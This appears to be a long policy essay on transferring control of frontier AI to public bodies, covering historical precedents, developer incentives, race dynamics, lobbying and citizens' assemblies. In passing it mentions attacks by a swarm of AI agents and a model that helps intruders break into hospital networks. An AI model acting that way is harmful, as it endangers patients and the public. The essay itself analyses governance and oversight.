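| What happened in the first test? | It blocked the .org sale after a state official stepped in | It stayed on air but kept the opposition off | It kept the bombs because the president agreed |

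### How far this carries over to AI

None of these governments had to take control from a powerful private owner that wanted to keep it. The Commerce Department gave up its own role, the Army answered to the president, and the manufacturers held a licence that was about to run out. AI developers have no licence that expires. Unless a legislature acts, they can keep making decisions about their models indefinitely, and nobody has to choose a successor by a set date. A law requiring developers to renew their permission to train frontier models every few years would create such a date, and the BBC's history suggests this could be useful even if the first few renewals were routine.

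The most obvious difference with AI is the money. Britain bought out the BBC's shareholders for what would be a few million pounds today. The shareholders could accept because they would still sell radios whoever made the programmes. The nearest equivalent in AI is a chip maker, which can sell to a public laboratory as easily as to a private one. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the use of their models, so a handover that kept a profitable model off the market would directly cost their shareholders money. ICANN's conduct is not very reassuring either, since it hesitated for months over a sale worth $1.13 billion, and Anthropic was worth more than 1,500 times that after its first day of trading.

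The rights handed over need not include ownership, though. ICANN never owned the businesses that sell internet names, and many of them have done very well under its rules. Handing over only decisions about AI releases would likewise leave the companies' shares with their current owners. The shares would lose value if the new body often blocked releases, but the public would not have to spend trillions of dollars to buy them.

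AI would also be harder to hand over because it has competing owners, while each earlier handover dealt with a single holder. Britain had competing radio manufacturers, but the Post Office had already made them combine, which it could do because nobody could broadcast legally without its permission. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a legal monopoly, which was fairly easy because the government already owned the plants. If one AI developer gave up control today, its rivals would gain customers and perhaps staff. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to the airwaves because they are scarce. A government could restrict large chip purchases to developers that accept an overseer, but it could not bind a foreign developer that already has enough chips.

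The people who knew how things worked also stayed on after the earlier handovers. Reith and his staff remained, contractors went on running the atomic plants, and the internet's technical staff moved to an affiliate of ICANN. Few of them had any financial reason to leave. AI researchers may own shares worth millions and can choose between several employers, so a new institution would have to work harder to keep them. But technical staff who want a handover can help bring it about, as the atomic scientists did. They could explain the technology to senators better than anyone else, and the country needed their work. The AI employees who asked Washington in July to prepare for international pacing are in a similar position, although their employers are also lobbying, with far more money than the Army's allies had in 1945.

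Even the quickest of these handovers took more than a year. The Atomic Energy Commission then spent three months without confirmed leaders, which did little lasting harm because no other country had a bomb yet. An AI regulator that put off its big decisions for three months could miss the release of a dangerous model. The regulator's designers could reduce that risk by letting the old overseer keep its powers until the new one had confirmed leaders and a working staff, as NTIA kept its role until the internet groups had finished their plan.

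They would also have to write rules for a technology nobody could predict. Mitchell-Thomson admitted in 1926 that he could not foresee how radio would develop, so he agreed to reopen the BBC's finances after two years. An AI institution would probably need a review sooner than that. But each review gives ministers and companies a chance to weaken the institution, so it would be safer to review its technical rules often and its appointments and income much less often.

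## Why do those in control resist, and what could change their minds?

AI developers can refuse to hand over control, and several groups besides their executives would lose something if control moved. These groups have different reasons to resist, so a concession that satisfies investors may not satisfy founders or the White House.

### What each group would lose

Investors paid for growth, and an overseer who can hold back a model can slow that growth. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, the company would need almost 12 years to take in the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing. Its plans therefore depend on selling much more capable models soon.

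*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favour of pacing, raises the concern that the two leading companies must pay off debts and justify their valuations. The valuation seems to put more pressure on Anthropic than the debts do. The company held $131 billion in October, nearly twice the commitments falling due over the next year, so it could afford to wait a few months for a new model. A legal limit on recursive self-improvement would hurt it more than that delay. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes such self-improvement the core business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

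Money is less of a motive for the founders, who have pledged to give most of theirs away and whose special voting share pays them nothing. They believe they are safer than whoever would replace them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that good practices are possible and competition pushes others to copy them. When one of these practices persuades a recruit to join, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

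Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, puts the founders' reasoning into rough numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then Anthropic would double the risk of disaster from 20% to 40% by stopping alone.

The logic is sound if the numbers are right, but rivals can make the same calculation about Anthropic. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started his own AI company in 2023 promising a safer approach. At most one of these developers can be the safest, and outside evaluators with access to all of them could at least compare their records.

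Employees have money and careers at stake. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million if a delay cut the price by a fifth. That makes it more impressive that over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to prepare for a slower pace.

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would lose little if AI developers changed owners, because a public laboratory would need chips too. A slowdown in AI development would be much worse for Nvidia, since developers would order fewer chips. That probably helps explain why its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed new rules.

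The White House has its own control to protect. Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth* reports him saying that the United States must not lose a technological race with China, and that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A president who believes this has no reason to give an independent body a veto. Trump also takes a close interest in who runs the companies. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, and *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him a little over a week later, hours after Trump called for it and after senior officials had given their views.

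### Why neither company stops first

Suppose two developers, Company A and Company B, must each decide whether to slow down for six months or keep racing. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Company A's score comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both slow down, each scores 3, because safety research gets time to catch up and neither company falls behind the other. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that the extra time would matter even if AI systems did most of the safety research. If only one company slows down, it loses its customers and the world is not much safer.

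A scores one point more by racing, whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B slows down, 1 instead of 0 if B races). The same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Sincere promises don't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking its promise, but a penalty can. If a regulator took 2 points from any company that raced, racing alone would score only 2, and both companies would do better to slow down.

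But perhaps the companies care enough about safety to value a shared slowdown more than winning a reckless race. Suppose racing alone scores 2 instead of 4. Then each company would slow down if it were more than 50% sure that the other would too. No fine would be necessary, but each company would need good evidence about what its rival was doing. Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of it.

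Trusting rivals to keep their word gets harder as their number grows. If a developer has four competitors and each is 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all four do is 66%. At 80% each, it falls to 41%.

Which version is closer to the truth matters a lot, because inspection might be enough in one and useless without penalties in the other. Anthropic's recent conduct offers a clue. It has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training. For a law that would bind every company, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters for both figures. If Amodei means both, Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. But Anthropic gives up little by agreeing to a law that may never pass, so its 14-day promise is better evidence than Amodei's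 proposal.

### The race between states

The United States and China face much the same choice, but no regulator can fine either of them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American companies delayed by six weeks and China did not, they would give up 12% to 23% of that lead.

Whether this is too much depends on what the lead is for. Trump treats AI as a race to win. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he would spend part of the lead on safety and use export controls on chips to keep China from catching up. These two aims conflict a little. Tighter controls mean America loses less of its lead by slowing down, but they also give Beijing another reason to suspect that any joint agreement is meant to hold China back.

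Amodei also welcomed the hotline that the White House set up with China in September for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI.

The Chinese threat is a real reason for caution about slowing down, but it is also a convenient excuse. One test is whether a company would accept a rule that slowed every American developer equally and left the United States ahead. A company that refused would be protecting something besides the national lead.

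### The commitment problem

Even without a race, a deal can fail because of a commitment problem, where one side cannot be trusted to keep its promise once power has moved. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) to explain why rich elites gave the vote to people who would probably tax them.

In their account, elites feared revolution. They could have offered the poor money instead of votes, but they could have stopped paying once the crowds went home. Giving people the vote was a more believable offer, because voters would keep some power after the danger had passed. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which followed serious riots, raised the electorate from about 500,000 to about 800,000. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered another explanation in 2004. They argued that some of the elite wanted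 reform because a larger electorate pushed politicians to spend on public services instead of favours. Some AI companies may similarly want rules that would spare them a ruinous race.

After an accident, an AI developer can promise to be careful and then drop the promise once the public loses interest. A transfer of control rights would last longer. But the developer's owners also worry about a broken promise. If they give up control in return for compensation, a later Congress might cut the payments, and the owners would no longer have the bargaining power that got them the deal.

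A simple condition, offered only as an illustration, shows how much this distrust can cost. An owner accepts a handover if

q·C ≥ (1 − p)·V

V is the value of keeping control, p is the chance of losing it anyway without payment, C is the compensation, and q is the chance that the government honours the deal. The left side is what the owner can expect from accepting, and the right side is what they can expect from refusing.

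| Situation | V | p | q | Smallest acceptable C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 160 |
| Courts can enforce the payment | 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 89 |
| A law is likely to take control anyway | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Both of these changes | 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 44 |
| Control becomes more valuable and the public weaker | 300 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 540 |

In the starting case, the owner expects to keep 80 by refusing and has only a 50% chance of being paid, so the public must offer 160 for something worth 100. Either a more reliable promise or a more serious threat would alone cut the price by almost half.

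The price also depends on how much control moves. If the public asked only for a veto over the most dangerous releases, and that veto were worth 5 to the owner, the price would be 8 at the starting odds. A major weakness of the condition is that it assumes owners care only about the expected payment, which is truer of a pension fund than of a founder who believes that a rival would end the world.

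### Why waiting may raise the price

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can strike or refuse to pay or fight. If AI does more of this work, institutions can prosper while giving less attention to the people who used to do it. Some oil states already work this way, because their governments live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' consent.

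In the condition, automation would lower p, the chance that owners lose control anyway, and more capable AI would raise V. The last row of the table combines both changes, and the price there is more than three times the original.

One objection is that political power doesn't depend only on economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that today's voting rights developed in societies that needed mass participation, and might not survive without it. Nobody knows how quickly those rights would erode, if at all. But a handover that relies on public pressure is probably safer while companies and governments still need the public.

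### Lobbying and elections

Companies can also lower p directly by persuading politicians not to act. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, which is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules and opposes a patchwork of state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

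Anthropic backed the other side that month, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, but by early 2026 the two largest funds backing lighter rules had nearly ten times as much as Anthropic gave.

The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 how such money can deter opposition. Its main political group, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of large companies who was running for the Senate in California. She lost, though she might have lost anyway. Other candidates learned that opposing the industry could bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against them, and Fairshake did not have to attack each one. Leading the Future has followed a similar plan.

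### Resistance to a slowdown in 2026

Both companies and government have resisted. Public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang helped stall the White House's plan for a public-private AI regulator, according to a September 2026 report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing The Information. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. The companies that objected most strongly thus helped prevent a rule that would have bound them, leaving its supporters to set standards that would restrain only themselves.

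In mid-September Amodei published a plan to slow gains in frontier AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic to only one of the plan's three steps, letting evaluators work inside the company. The other two needed rival companies and foreign governments to cooperate. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning at the time, with two profitable quarters and a claimed future market of $30 trillion. A leader gains from any agreement that freezes everyone's position, so its rivals have reason to distrust its proposal, even if it is sincere. Having an outside body set the limits would reduce that suspicion.

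Trump rejected the idea within days. In a burst of posts, he called AI risk a hoax and asked why AI bosses would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. Austin thinks the later White House Accord left the administration free to approve the cooperation it liked and use antitrust law against any it didn't. A Federal Trade Commission official said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely," using Trump's preferred abbreviation for AI.

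In the two-company game, a regulator could make racing less attractive by fining companies that race, whereas Trump's threat penalized slowing down.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's offer

Anthropic will extend the six-week training delay that Amodei announced on November 30 if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the company gave up roughly as much progress in six weeks as it would have in a 12-week delay in 2025.

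Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $250 billion to the company's value. One day of trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, and buyers may have been responding to other news. But the rise counts against the claim that the market leaves executives no choice.

Critics thought Anthropic had offered very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training one set of models and the next. METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell, but most outsiders can't.

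The 14-day wait drew more scorn. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50, but after reading the new essay he changed that to 85. He imagines that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days per generation that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months, which could make a real difference to safety research.

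OpenAI made its own offer on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

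A shared limit requires a common way to measure models. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that predicting the next word is about as hard for the model as choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't capture everything that matters. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, and this later training can make it much better at breaking into computers without improving its perplexity.

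Anthropic has acted alone but on a small scale, while OpenAI has proposed something larger that depends on its rivals. Neither move hands over control, because the companies could undo both on their own. Still, the offers suggest that both companies would let an outside body require more of them than they will do voluntarily.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that fears losing ground could promise to slow down only once its rivals make the same promise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked this way. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no early signatory had to bear the cost alone. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

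Anthropic could publish a commitment to wait 60 days after training each frontier model. The commitment would take effect once OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX had signed the same text and admitted evaluators. This would test whether the companies' stated preferences were real, since a developer that refused to sign could no longer blame the others. The companies' lawyers would worry about antitrust law, so it would be safer for Congress to write the condition into a statute. Any one of the four could block the arrangement by refusing, so the condition should probably require fewer than all of them.

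### Liability and compensation

Liability affects each company separately. Amodei opposes any law that would weaken it, and wants developers to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

Liability deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion cannot pay more than it has, so its shareholders face an expected loss of only $17.5 billion. If the release would earn $30 billion, they gain by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover this one.

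Compensation might win over investors if they trusted that they would receive it. A credible promise helped win over Britain's doctors in 1948. That February they voted by nearly nine to one against joining the new National Health Service, partly because they feared that the government would turn them all into salaried state employees. The health minister, Aneurin Bevan, promised a law to stop any minister from doing this without Parliament's approval. Opposition fell sharply in a second vote in May, and the service opened in July. Money also helped, since Bevan had let hospital specialists keep their private patients, but the written guarantee did much to persuade family doctors.

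A government that ordered a pause could similarly offer to compensate companies for computers left idle. Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure bill is about $8 billion for six weeks, and the cost of a pause would be lower because most of the machines could go on serving customers. But payment would reward companies for having made themselves expensive to stop. It also wouldn't persuade founders who want to stay in charge because they distrust everyone else. They would need evidence that the new institution was competent, and perhaps a period in which it worked alongside them.

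### Employees, voters and accidents

Employees have the most immediate power, because companies still need them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back by threatening to quit, and they could have used the same threat to demand outside oversight. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and described colleagues who "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His departure caused public alarm. One resignation does not stop a training run, but several hundred people might if they agreed to leave together unless their employer accepted an independent veto. Employees may not keep this power. METR attributes much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI, and a company that needs fewer researchers will have less to fear from a walkout.

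Most voters already favour stricter control. Besides the majorities for federal regulation and independent standards, Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans supported a pause in AI development and data centre construction. But such polls don't sway politicians who expect people to vote on prices or the war with Iran. Opposition to AI is more effective locally, where residents can press officials to refuse planning permission for a data centre. That could slow the industry's growth, but it wouldn't give anyone a say over what trained models do.

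Accidents can change minds faster than arguments. In 2023, Amodei thought pausing made little sense. He changed his view partly because AI was advancing faster and partly because of the attacks by OpenAI's swarm of agents. Trump saw the same year's events but dismissed the warnings, so a president may need more evidence than an engineer to be convinced.

A worse accident might convince more people, but the result depends on whether lawmakers have a bill ready. Senator Estes Kefauver spent years investigating the American drug industry, and by the summer of 1962 his opponents had gutted his bill for stricter rules. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it within three months. The law required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked before selling them,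 a requirement they had resisted when the public was paying less attention.

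## Who should design and direct the transition?

If an AI accident creates an opening like the one thalidomide gave Kefauver, somebody will need a design ready, and people will ask who authorised them to write it. A handover's steering body is the group that designs and directs it. This group need not govern afterwards, and there are good reasons to give that job to different people.

### Founders without a mandate

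The people who write an institution's founding rules can't get their authority from those rules, as the institution itself later will. In February 1787 the American Congress called a convention in Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation", the agreement that then joined the states. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and declared that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it, although the Articles required all 13 to agree to any change. The delegates got their authority only afterwards, when elected conventions in the states approved the text.

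This difficulty is fairly mild for an American AI agency, because Congress already has the power to create one. It is much worse for an international institution, because no existing body has authority over both the American and Chinese governments.

The political theorist Jon Elster found in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis, such as a revolution, a lost war or the collapse of a regime. Sweden, a rare exception, spent almost two decades calmly preparing its 1974 constitution. Writing rules that should last for generations takes patience, but people tend to agree to do it only when they are frightened. A steering body convened after an AI disaster would have a strong mandate but very little time.

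The people who write a constitution also have their own motives. A politician who expects to become president will probably want a strong presidency. Elster therefore concludes that a constitution should be written by a specially convened assembly rather than by the ordinary legislature, which will be bound by it. The same rule for AI would bar anyone who expects to run the new regulator, or to answer to it, from drafting its powers.

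France broke this rule in 1958. Charles de Gaulle took office in June under the threat of a military revolt, and over the summer his ministers and advisers drafted a constitution with a powerful presidency. Voters approved it in September by about four to one, and de Gaulle won the presidency in December. But the constitution is still in force, so self-interested founders can produce a durable one.

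The wider evidence for Elster's rule is thin. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, gathered data on how countries adopted 460 constitutions between 1789 and 2005. Executives took part in 51% of cases, and in another 19% an ordinary legislature acted alone. Spain's parliament wrote the 1978 constitution while governing the country, and about nine in ten voters approved it. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, also rejects the simple view that legislatures write constitutions to bind others and free themselves.

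It seems safer to treat the rule as a presumption. If people with a stake do write the rules, somebody without that stake should be able to reject the result. Elster calls this a downstream constraint. Drafters who know that voters must approve their text will consider more carefully what voters want. An upstream constraint comes from whoever sets up the drafting body, as when the US government told the designers of the internet naming handover that it would reject any government-led plan. Upstream constraints are weaker because an assembly may ignore its instructions once it has met, as the delegates in Philadelphia did.

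### Six candidates

| Steering body | Authority | Knowledge of AI | Conflict of interest | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company founders | Only over their own companies | Highest | Severe | Weeks |
| The president | Elected, but needs Congress for lasting powers | Good, with help from the agencies | Severe if the regulator answers to the White House | Weeks |
| Congress | Strongest within the United States | Uneven | Moderate | A year or more |
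| Appointed experts | Borrowed from whoever appoints them | High | Depends on who has employed them | Months |
| Multistakeholder group | Weak outside its own members | High and varied | Every member has one | About two years for internet naming |
| Citizens' assembly | Weak unless officials commit to its results | Low at first | Low | Months |

Company founders can start without waiting for anyone, and they know what an overseer would need to inspect. An institution designed against their wishes might also lose the staff it depends on. But founders who design the transition would be setting limits on themselves. When Anthropic's founders redesigned the company for the stock market, the new arrangement guaranteed them a majority of the general vote. Founders could share most of what they know by testifying to a steering body, without sitting on it.

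Among the candidates in the table, only a president has won a national election, sees classified intelligence and can negotiate with Beijing. These are advantages in an emergency. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, a president who designed an AI regulator could also dismiss its head. Austin argues that legitimate governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable, and that the administration's arrangements of autumn 2026 were none of these.

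Elster's warning about legislatures applies less to Congress designing an AI regulator than to a legislature writing a constitution, because members of Congress would not run the regulator and so would not be writing their own powers. Their conflict of interest is indirect and comes mostly from the campaign money described earlier. Congress also has a better claim to authority than any other American candidate for the role, since voters can remove its members and its laws bind every developer, but it may not pass a law at all.

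Appointed experts could write a competent draft in a few months. Defenders of this approach can point out that most people already trust specialists to set safety limits for aircraft and medicines. In AI, though, many of the best-qualified specialists have worked for a developer or hold shares in one. DemNext, a research group that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues in *AI governance* that experts, politicians or technology companies cannot settle political questions about AI on their own.

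A multistakeholder group includes the people who will have to carry out the rules, so its plans tend to be workable. This approach suited internet naming because engineers could have ignored a bad scheme. But the seats go to organised interests. Google can send a lawyer to every meeting for two years, while patients at a hospital that intruders might attack have no organisation to represent them.

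The last candidate is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to study a question and recommend or decide. Its members have no donors and no seats to defend, and the assembly disbands when its work is over. In 2024 Taiwan used one to decide how to deal with fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose a representative group of 447 people. They talked in groups of ten, and each member had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go forward. That July, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers.

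An assembly can also deliberate quickly. One on Los Angeles's city charter in early 2026 deliberated for 26 hours over two weekends, according to *Allocracy*, an account by one of its organisers. But its supporters spent years preparing for it, and 26 hours would leave members little time to learn how frontier models are tested.

### A global assembly to set the pace

The most ambitious plan for a citizens' assembly on AI came in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all spoken in favour of slowing down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the companies and governments are in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag, and they chase hares only when they stop trusting one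 another.

In this analogy, the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is a temporary lead. The remedy is assurance, which requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Because the companies hire their own evaluators and set the risk thresholds, Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' reports would reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

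A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described how a worldwide process could work. It has three tiers, so that something exists even if time runs out:

1. The big AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
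2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems acting as facilitators.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would take up the main questions, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The United Nations would convene the final assembly. No court could enforce the result, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Governments often violate the declaration, but campaigners can cite it against them. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips.

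### Would anyone obey it?

Assurance that rivals will also slow down is enough only if developers value a shared slowdown more than winning alone. In that case, known as a stag hunt, a trusted witness could change the outcome by raising each company's confidence in its rival above the 50% needed in the earlier two-company example. If developers value winning alone more, even complete confidence in their rivals won't change their choice. Landemore and Tang think the real situation is a stag hunt. That is plausible for executives who fear losing control of their own systems, but less plausible for a president who calls AI risk a hoax.

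The penalties are also weakest against the United States, the country that matters most, because it designs most chips and others could not easily deny them to it. The UN would be an awkward choice to convene the assembly, since its members are the national governments from which the assembly is supposed to be independent, and the United States voted against even the UN's advisory panel on AI.

An assembly drawn in proportion to population would add to the US government's objections. Of 100 members, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but it would give the United States a much smaller share than the 61% of votes it had when Intelsat began.

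Chance also matters in a small assembly. Suppose 55% of the world's people favour a limit and 45% oppose it. If 100 people were chosen by simple random selection, a majority of them would oppose the limit about 13% of the time, before anyone had heard any evidence. With 1,000 members, the risk falls below one in a thousand. Organisers can reduce the error by matching the members to the population, but a narrow vote in a group of 100 should not decide much.

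A group can also be too large. Elster (2008), in *The optimal design of a constitution making process*, wants an assembly large enough to prevent bargaining but small enough for members to exchange views properly. A survey of a billion chatbot users is far too large for that, so Landemore adds the later tiers. Landemore also concedes that the first tier would miss people who don't use AI and that the chatbots might distort the answers. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent. The proposed remedies are to report results by region, have several companies' models check one another, and let people correct the draft.

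Those remedies leave the companies in charge of the first questions. That is a serious defect by Elster's rule, because a company could ask what its chatbot should say about religion and never ask who should be able to stop a release. An outside body could write the questions and publish the anonymised answers. Landemore answers the complaint that the first draft would lack legitimacy by arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. The correction took about 130 years in the United States. Her argument is reasonable for a text that people can amend, but weak for any decision about AI that nobody could reverse.

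Some critics doubt that assemblies chosen by lot can see a political decision through. *AI and democratic publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that enthusiasts for such assemblies neglect the lasting groups through which people normally take part in politics. A union or a party can still press for a decision five years later, long after an assembly has disbanded. The political scientist Yanina Welp (2026) argues in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* that assemblies also do not restore trust in politics.

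The first global assembly partly supports this. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people by lot from around the world to discuss climate change, and added local assemblies that anyone could run. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded that institutions do not act on citizens' proposals without outside pressure, and recommended working with the media and social movements as well as officials. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a permanent successor was being set up, again starting with climate. They hope such an assembly could educate millions of people about AI, which would give the assembly some of the support it lacks.

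An assembly also can't respond to an incident overnight. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that it set limits in advance, within which officials could act quickly, and later review whether they acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could not judge in a week whether new filters work on the model that sometimes helps intruders break into hospital networks. But it could decide a year earlier what failure rate would rule out a release, and check afterwards whether the regulator had kept to that limit.

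### Ireland, Iceland and Chile

Ireland held the best-known successful citizens' assembly. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to match the population and chaired by a Supreme Court judge. One of its tasks was to consider the Eighth Amendment, a clause of the constitution that gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman and so prohibited almost all abortions. The members met for five weekends, heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners from both sides, and voted in April 2017. Of those voting, 87% opposed keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reason, usually within a time limit.

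Many politicians had expected more cautious recommendations. An all-party committee then studied them and proposed repeal, with abortion on request up to 12 weeks. On May 25, 2018, 66.4% of voters approved repeal, and parliament passed a new abortion law that December.

Irish opinion had been changing for years, so the assembly wasn't solely responsible for the outcome. It probably helped most by showing nervous politicians that ordinary people could discuss the subject and reach a clear view. The method doesn't always work. After a later assembly on gender equality, the government put two amendments, in its own wording, to voters in March 2024. Voters rejected one by about two to one and the other by nearly three to one.

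Iceland came closer to Elster's advice on drafting. After its banks collapsed in 2008, about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, met for a day to discuss what values a new constitution should express. Voters then elected 25 people from 522 candidates to write it. Members of parliament could not stand. Only about 36% of voters took part, and the Supreme Court annulled the election over faults in how officials ran it. Parliament appointed nearly all the same people anyway. They published drafts online, invited comments and unanimously agreed on a final text in four months.

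In October 2012, two-thirds of those voting in an advisory referendum in Iceland wanted the draft to be the basis for a new constitution. Politicians had been kept out of the drafting, but parliament still had to approve the draft, and then approve it again after an election. The draft would have made natural resources national property, which worried the owners of fishing quotas, and given every vote equal weight, which threatened politicians from overrepresented rural districts. Parliament's session ended in 2013 without a final vote.

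Chile let voters make the final decision on its proposed constitution. After mass protests in 2019, 78% of voters in a referendum supported writing a new one. In 2021 they elected a convention of 155 members, split equally or almost equally between men and women, with 17 seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. Each article needed the support of two-thirds of the members. The main conservative list won only 37 seats, 15 short of the number needed to block an article, so the left had little reason to compromise. The convention proposed a constitution of 388 articles, which 62% of voters rejected in September 2022.

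Turnout rose from a little over 40% in the election for the convention to 86% in the vote on its draft, because voting was compulsory the second time. The convention represented the people who chose to vote in its election. Chile tried again with 24 appointed experts, who prepared a text for a new elected council. This time the right had enough seats to rewrite the text without the left, and 56% of voters rejected the result in December 2023. Both sides overreached when they had the chance, and voters left the old constitution in place.

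### What AI developers have asked the public

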